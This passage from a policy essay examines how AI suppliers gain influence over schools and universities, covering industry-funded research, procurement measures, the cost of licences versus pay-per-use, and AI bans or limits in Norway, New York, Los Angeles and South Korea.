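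Funding can also determine which questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed research on this effect. Of the 19 studies that had measured it, 17 found that industry favoured topics connected to products it could sell. In education, this would mean many studies of how best to use a chatbot and few of whether spending the same money on smaller classes would do more good. This could happen without any dishonesty by researchers if grants were available only for the first subject.

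Some company research reflects badly on the company's own products. In 2026, Anthropic, which sells AI to programmers, published a study by two of its researchers, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. They reported that programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI's help scored substantially worse on a test taken without it. This makes it hard to dismiss company research outright, though outsiders cannot know how many studies a company has left unpublished.

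Suppliers have a good argument for being involved in the research. Only OpenAI holds the full record of what students asked and how the chatbot answered, and a school version such as Estonia's Iti cannot be tested in a trial without its maker's help. If suppliers were excluded, researchers would be left with small experiments on consumer chatbots. Cooperation is safer if the researchers register their plan before they see any data, own the analysis, and have a written right to publish by a fixed date whatever they find. The study that Microsoft must fund under its agreement with the teachers' union comes close to this. OpenAI has committed to sharing the Estonian findings publicly. This is useful but weaker than a right to publish held by the researchers, because the company could keep its promise by releasing its own summary when it chooses.

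### What an economics course did to judges

Even sound research affects policy only through the people who read it, and companies also reach those people directly. The best long-run evidence on the effects of privately funded training for public decision-makers concerns American judges. In 1976 Henry Manne, a law professor, began running an intensive economics course of about two weeks for federal judges. Companies and conservative foundations paid for it, and well-known economists taught it. By 1999 almost half of federal judges had attended.

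Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied the course in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022). Using published federal appeals court opinions and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts, they compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of other judges over the same years. After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions and made more conservative decisions in economic cases. They also ruled against regulatory agencies more often, were more lenient towards possible monopolies and imposed longer prison sentences.

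Judges chose whether to attend the course, so some who were already growing sceptical of regulation may have signed up for that reason and would have changed their rulings anyway. The economists answer that the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and had more applicants than places. Places went to judges in the order they applied, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so the judges who had attended did not simply receive different ones. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it remains possible that judges applied when their views were already shifting.

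The judges may also have been right to change their minds. What they learned about the economics of monopolies could have given them good reasons to rule differently. The study measures how much the judges changed, but not whether the change made for better law. The longer criminal sentences are harder to defend this way, since the course was not mainly about crime.

The effect should be weaker on education officials than on judges. Federal judges serve for life, while ministers change every few years and can be contradicted by civil servants, rival suppliers and parliaments. An OpenAI meeting also lasts only a few days, while the judges attended two weeks of lectures. On the other hand, Manne's funders were paying to promote a general outlook, with no contract at stake, and the judges were not his customers. OpenAI's partners in Slovakia and Kazakhstan meet a company whose product they already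 use and whose success they have announced. Researchers could check at little cost whether ministries' vocabulary changes as the judges' did. They could compare documents that ministries published before and after joining a supplier's network, and see whether phrases such as "capability overhang" spread faster there than in ministries that never joined.

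## How schools and governments limit a supplier's hold

Even an official who has come to share a supplier's outlook can write a contract that is easy to leave. Schools and governments have at least ten ways to limit what a supplier gains from an agreement. Most are cheap compared with the licence, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

| Measure | Influence it limits | Main cost to the buyer | Evidence so far |
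|---|---|---|---|
| Open bidding | Power over price and terms | Staff time and delay | Little, since the best-documented buyers skipped it |
| Short terms and price caps | Price rises once users depend on the tool | Frequent renegotiation | Buyers gained exits, then renewed |
| Several suppliers behind one interface | Habit and lock-in | Staff to run it, fewer features | Works technically; effect on habits unmeasured |
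| Export of chats and assistants | Switching costs | Small | A partial success in Australia |
| Limits on data use | Gains from pupils' data | Small, but breaches are hard to detect | Danish orders changed Google's practice |
| Independent evaluation | Control over the evidence | Research money and waiting | Independent trials have shown what usage counts hide |
| Hosting open models | Sudden changes, access to data | Hardware and specialists | In use at universities |
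| Public or national models | Foreign control of the assistant's behaviour | Large public investment | No results from schools |
| Age limits | Habits formed early | Enforcement, less practice with AI | Too new |
| Declining to buy | Everything that depends on the school | Lost benefits, more use of private accounts | The first bans lasted months |

### Bids, terms and price caps

Open bidding helps a buyer most before anyone has used the product. In August 2026, the University of South Carolina renewed its OpenAI contract for one year at $2.5 million without seeking bids. Its head of technology, Brice Bible, said that Claude and Gemini would have cost much more and that faculty and students were "already deeply embedded" in ChatGPT, according to States Newsroom's *USC among top college users of ChatGPT, renews OpenAI contract for $2.5M* (2026). California State University gave similar reasons.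 If both universities compared prices correctly, open bidding might not have saved them money, but holding it while they could still easily leave could have won them better terms, such as a right to export chats.

South Carolina's first contract also shows how quickly use can outgrow a budget. The university paid for one million credits, the units in which OpenAI charges for advanced features, and used 30 million. OpenAI forgave the extra bill of about $1 million because, in Bible's words, "they did not want to lose us." A buyer that a supplier wants to keep has some bargaining power. But the free extra credits also let thousands of people get used to features that the university now has to ration. Students get 60 credits a month, enough for one long research report and two images.

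OpenAI's move to usage charges, which took effect in July 2026, makes an ordinary price cap less useful. The University of Connecticut's basic licence still costs $236 a year, but UConn's *ChatGPT Edu Renewals and Pricing* says that the newest models now use credits from a weekly allowance of 60. A cap on the licence price would not have prevented this change, because that price stayed the same. To prevent it, the contract would also have to fix the price of a credit and list the features that do not use any.

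The University of Maryland's *UMD ChatGPT Edu Billing & Usage Guide* lists four plans that cost from $30 to $400 a month. Each price equals $10 plus four cents per included credit, which suggests that buyers should ask about the price of credits. Connecticut also puts a credit at about four cents.

Without limits on each user, costs can rise quickly. Seoul National University used 62 million credits in about a month after it introduced ChatGPT Edu, exceeding its budget of 3.1 billion won (about $2.3 million) for the year, according to the Korean technology newspaper ETNews (*대학가 AI 토큰 비용 골치*, 2026). The university then set a limit for each user. South Korea's planned subsidy of 20 billion won for students' AI subscriptions would pay for about six months of use at that rate at this one university.

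A short contract lets the buyer leave, as does a yearly cancellation option like California State University's, but the buyer also needs an alternative.

### Several suppliers behind one interface

A university can build its own chat service. Students log in to the university's web page, and software passes each message to a model from one of several companies. The university pays for the text the models process and can switch models without changing the page students use.

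The University of Michigan runs its own AI service, U-M GPT. All active students, faculty and staff can use it free, up to 75 prompts an hour, according to the university's *Getting Started with ITS AI Services*. The university's *ITS AI Services Pricing* lists 48 models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in a separate toolkit for departments.

The University of Michigan still relies heavily on one supplier. Its *Emerging Technology* reports that the university upgraded U-M GPT to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the departments' toolkit, only OpenAI's models are approved for patients' health data. Most students will probably use whichever model the page offers first. The interface makes it much easier for Michigan to replace OpenAI, but does less to widen the range of models students learn to use.

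The University of Sydney took a different approach with Cogniti, a platform on which teachers build AI assistants for their own courses and control how each one teaches. About 100 institutions were using or testing it by June 2025, according to the university's *Cogniti, an AI stunt double for teachers, wins AFR AI award* (2025). A year later, the university began offering Cogniti through Microsoft's online marketplace, as it announced in *University's homegrown AI education platform goes global on Microsoft Marketplace* (2026). It now depends partly on Microsoft to reach other universities.

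ETNews reported that Chungnam National University in South Korea has offered 57 models since March 2026, with 5,000 credits a month for each person. The city of Seoul planned a smaller service that would give each of 1,000 high-school students and older learners access to nine paid models and up to about $14 of use a month (Lee, 2026, *Seoul Learn offers students free access to ChatGPT, other premium AI tools*). That use would cost the city at most about $168,000 a year.

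Singapore's education ministry builds AI tools into the Student Learning Space, the national platform for schools, with its own safeguards (Singapore's Ministry of Education, 2026). The ministry was already trying several suppliers' tools when the government told parliament in July 2026 that it would keep access to a range of models for resilience (answer reproduced in the opposition Workers' Party's *Written answers to WP's oral questions and written questions*, 2026). If one supplier withdrew, pupils would keep the same login and lessons.

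Singapore can do this because its ministry and the government's technology agency employ people who build software. A country without them would have to hire a contractor, and might then depend on the contractor instead. Singapore has also planned to give citizens who take AI courses free subscriptions to premium AI tools, and was discussing this with Google, Manus, Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2026 (The Star's *Singaporeans to receive free premium AI subscriptions from second half of 2026* (2026)). Adults in that scheme would use the companies' own branded products.

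### What 10,000 students would cost

Suppose a university wants to give 10,000 students a chatbot for ordinary questions. It can buy a licence for each student, or run a shared interface and pay for each exchange, meaning one question and its answer. The comparison depends on three assumptions:

- The licence includes unlimited ordinary messages, as standard licences under OpenAI's new billing do. Advanced features are left out at first.
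- An exchange costs 1.5 cents. This is the middle of Michigan's estimate for a question of about 75 words and a one-page answer, on a service that uses OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.
- The interface costs $100,000 a year for hosting, support and part of a developer's time. This figure is invented.

If each student has one exchange a month, the university pays 10,000 × 12 × $0.015, or $1,800 a year. The number of monthly exchanges per student at which the two options cost the same is therefore:

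break-even use = (yearly cost of licences − $100,000) ÷ $1,800

| Licence price per student per month | Who was offered or pays it | Licences for 10,000 students, per year | Pay-per-use is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.18 | University of California | $21,600 | Never |
| $1.60 | California State University | $192,000 | 51 exchanges a month |
| $8.00 | California State, from the closest rival | $960,000 | 478 exchanges a month |
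| $10.00 | Maryland, for a seat without credits | $1,200,000 | 611 exchanges a month |

These are averages across all 10,000 students, including those who never log in. If half the students sent about 34 prompts a month, as Kazakhstan's active educators did, the average would be 17 and pay-per-use would cost about $131,000 a year, less than licences even at California State's price. If nine in ten students had 200 exchanges a month, pay-per-use would cost $424,000 a year, more than twice the cost of licences at California State's price but about a third of the cost at Maryland's.

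The result at the low end depends heavily on the invented $100,000 for the interface. If the interface cost $200,000, licences at $1.60 would be cheaper however little students used it. The university could lower its costs by sending simple questions to GPT-6 Luna, which costs a twentieth as much as GPT-6.1 Sol on Michigan's list. At that price, the break-even against California State's licence rises from 51 exchanges a month to about 1,020. Long conversations cost more because the model has to process the earlier text again, and Michigan puts the most expensive single exchange at 88 cents.

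A university with 10,000 students is unlikely to get the prices in the first two rows, which went to systems with hundreds of thousands of users. If a licence is about $10, pay-per-use is cheaper at almost any plausible level of ordinary use. A licence is often cheaper for the largest systems, but they could also build their own interface for the least money per student. The suppliers' lowest prices therefore go to the buyers best able to do without a licence.

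Advanced features strengthen the case for paying by use. At four cents a credit, Maryland's example rate for coding with GPT-5.5 is $5 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $30 per million output tokens. Michigan's pay-per-use prices are the same, so the licence brings no discount on coding beyond any included allowance. A message to a slower reasoning model costs ten credits, or 40 cents, which would buy an answer of about 13,000 tokens at Michigan's prices. Most answers are probably shorter, even counting the model's hidden reasoning, and would cost less if paid for by use.

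The calculation leaves out quality. ChatGPT comes with study mode, voice, agents and a phone app, and OpenAI pays a large staff to improve and secure them. A university's own page may lack some of these features, and a small technical team might take longer to fix a security fault. If students find the page clumsy, they will use something else, and its cost per exchange won't matter.

### Keeping the work, the data and the evidence

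A right to export makes the other ways of leaving a supplier more useful. An assistant that a teacher builds is mostly written instructions and course files, so moving it should be fairly easy. In 2025, the University of New England, in Australia, moved from Sydney's copy of Cogniti to one on its own systems. A university team transferred many assistants but warned that it might have missed newer ones. This was the easiest kind of move because both copies ran the same software. Moving to another company's model would also mean retesting each assistant, as it would for Estonia's app.

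Students' chats are harder to transfer usefully, because old conversations help a new chatbot less than the facts the previous one remembered. A downloadable copy would still let students keep their notes at little cost to the supplier, and a buyer could require one before signing a contract.

Limits on data use have the clearest record of changing a supplier's conduct. The Danish orders led Google to give up disputed uses of pupils' data. Such limits reduce what a supplier learns from schools, but they don't weaken the habit of using its products or make it easier to switch. The Austrian case showed that buyers who rely on these limits also need a way to check that the supplier complies.

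A buyer would learn from independent evaluation whether a product is worth keeping. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said in September 2026 that he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, except for research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026)). The city is allowing five AI tools in a limited number of high-school classes, and could study their effects by choosing by lottery which interested classes get them. Its announcement mentions no such plan, and campaigners have complained that the policy lacks measures for judging the tools.

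### Running the model yourself

A school has the most control if it hosts an open model itself, as Chinese universities can with DeepSeek's models. The University of Michigan has offered OpenAI's models alongside open models that run on its own machines.

Saving money is a weaker reason to use open models. Michigan charges departments 19 cents per million input tokens for one of DeepSeek's cheaper models, but 10 cents for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. A university that bought its own hardware would also pay for it during the summer, when students hardly use it. Self-hosting makes most sense where privacy or a fixed, testable version matters more than the newest features, such as in a law clinic or a long study of how students learn.

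A public model goes further, because a public body also decides how to train it. The best example is Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. The developers published the model, its training data and their methods, so a ministry could check which sources shaped the model's answers. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 per cent of the data is not in English. This would help a small language community more than a foreign company's promise to support its language better.

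Apertus is meant as a component for other developers, so a school would still need someone to build a tutor on it, filter harmful answers and maintain it. No published trial has measured its effect on pupils. Estonia's ethics centre warned that a domestic substitute might be weaker and less secure than a foreign service, and this risk grows as commercial models improve. Several small countries could share the cost of a public model, or keep one as a fallback and use commercial models for most work.

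### Age limits and moratoriums

Age limits delay a supplier's influence until pupils are older. In June 2026 Norway announced a near ban on generative AI in elementary schools, amid a broad decline in test scores (Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026)). Since the school year began in late August, pupils in grades 1 to 7 generally may not use it. Lower secondary pupils may use it cautiously under supervision, and older students learn to use it properly, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*.

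Singapore introduces AI in a similar sequence to Norway but starts earlier. Schools may not require pupils in Primary 1 to 3 to use chatbots for schoolwork, and supervised use begins in Primary 4, at about age ten, mainly with tools on the national platform (Singapore's Ministry of Education). Norway's rule protects more years of learning without AI, while Singapore's lets teachers guide pupils at an age when many have already started using it. Neither country has had its rules long enough to show which approach is better.

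According to Stan (2026), in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*, the European Union's AI Act regulates AI that schools use on pupils, such as grading software, but not chatbots that pupils use themselves. Member governments that want to limit pupils' use of chatbots therefore have to write their own rules.

In September 2026, New York City began a one-year ban on AI for children from pre-school to eighth grade, at about age 14. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's total. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), up to 50,000 high-school students may use one of five approved tools in class, with a trained teacher. One of the tools, for reading, is limited to 15 minutes a week, so pupils are unlikely to form a lifelong habit of using it. None of the five is a general chatbot such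 as ChatGPT, though education tools often run on a large company's model.

The city will also review every technology tool in its schools and remove any it does not judge "mission-critical to learning". This puts the burden of proof on suppliers, whereas under most agreements they provide access first and promise evidence later. The ban has exceptions, including for pupils with disabilities and multilingual learners, and teachers may still plan lessons with AI. Suppliers can therefore keep building relationships with staff during the ban.

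*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that Los Angeles announced its own one-year ban on the same day as New York, for an estimated 378,000 pupils on district devices. Some district officials had not known it was coming. Both cities had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it by May 2023. The new bans may last longer because organised groups of parents and teachers now support them. Some California teachers want a statewide pause until staff have training and pupils have stronger privacy protection (CalMatters, *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms*, 2026).

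### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea went furthest in the opposite direction before it reversed its policy. President Yoon Suk-yeol's government made AI-powered digital textbooks its flagship education reform, and schools began using them in the first half of 2025. The textbooks adapt to each pupil, and private publishers had invested heavily in building them. Parents and teachers objected to more screen time, risks to privacy and pupils' dependence on devices.

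On 4 August 2025 South Korea's National Assembly removed AI textbooks' legal status as textbooks. It narrowed the definition to printed and electronic books, excluding "learning support software using intelligent information technology", according to The Korea Herald's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education* reports that principals could still choose the software but had to find the money themselves. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*, use was expected to drop to 2 or 3 per cent the next term, and subscription fees to rise from the 50,000-won range to 100,000 won.

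A legislature can therefore end a national programme with one vote, even after schools have started to use it. The vote removed the public money and official approval that had made the products a default, but it did not forbid schools to use them. The change came within months of the launch, when few teachers had rebuilt their courses around the products. It would probably have been much harder after five years.

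The government's reversal hurt Korean companies badly. ETNews' *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (2026) reported that publishers including Chunjae Education and YBM were cutting developers and other staff. In the first nine months of 2026, Visang Education spent 37.3 per cent less on research than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media spent 66 per cent less, although both companies' sales and profits rose. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the publishers had finished building the textbooks. But such a sudden reversal gives local firms little reason to build for schools again.

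South Korea's new subsidy for university students could strengthen foreign suppliers, because it funds paid AI services of any brand and students already know ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If all 167 interested universities joined, each would receive an average of about 120 million won, or $90,000, enough for roughly 750 seats for a year at Maryland's basic price of $10 a month. Requiring that some of the money go to shared interfaces or local tools would preserve more choice but risk paying for products that students don't want.

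### When students use their own accounts

Restricting a school's AI tool can push pupils towards consumer accounts, which offer weaker protection. New York and Los Angeles can keep AI out of lessons, but they cannot stop pupils using it on their phones at home. In a 2025 survey by the Korea Press Foundation, 67.6 per cent of Korean teenagers had used AI in the previous week (권, 2026, *초등생 절반이 챗GPT 쓰는데…AI 교육은 여전히 '실과 한 단원'*).

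The University of New England built its own platform, Madgwick, partly for this reason. Its vice-chancellor, Chris Moran, argued that many students cannot afford the best models and that people who sign up directly should expect companies to train on their data (iTnews' *University of New England to give every student access to AI*). This is a good argument for giving students access to AI, whether through a university's own platform or a licence from OpenAI. It is much weaker for seven-year-olds, most of whom would not otherwise have an account.

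Supplying a tool does not solve the problem either, since most California State students who used ChatGPT kept to their own accounts. If only a quarter of users would switch to a university account, a university that declines to buy a licence puts the other three-quarters at no new risk. How much protection the remaining quarter lose depends on what the university offers instead. A cheap shared interface would protect them about as well as a licence if it is good enough for them to use.
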